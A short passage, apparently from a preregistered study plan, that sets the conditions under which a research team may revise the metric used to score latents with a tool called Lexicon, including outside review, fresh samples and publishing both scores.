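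The plan allows the team to change the metric only if a control fails or if someone can demonstrate a fault without looking at Lexicon's score, for example with a log showing that the software turned some latents down. An outsider who hasn't seen the score will decide whether the reason is good enough. The team may then repair the metric on its old model, but it must repeat the controls and draw 200 new latents with a new random seed. It will publish both scores side by side and report how many attempts it made. The team may not change the metric because of a low score or an argument it could have made before registering the plan. If somebody thinks of a better metric later, the team can register a new study, and the old result stays in the record.
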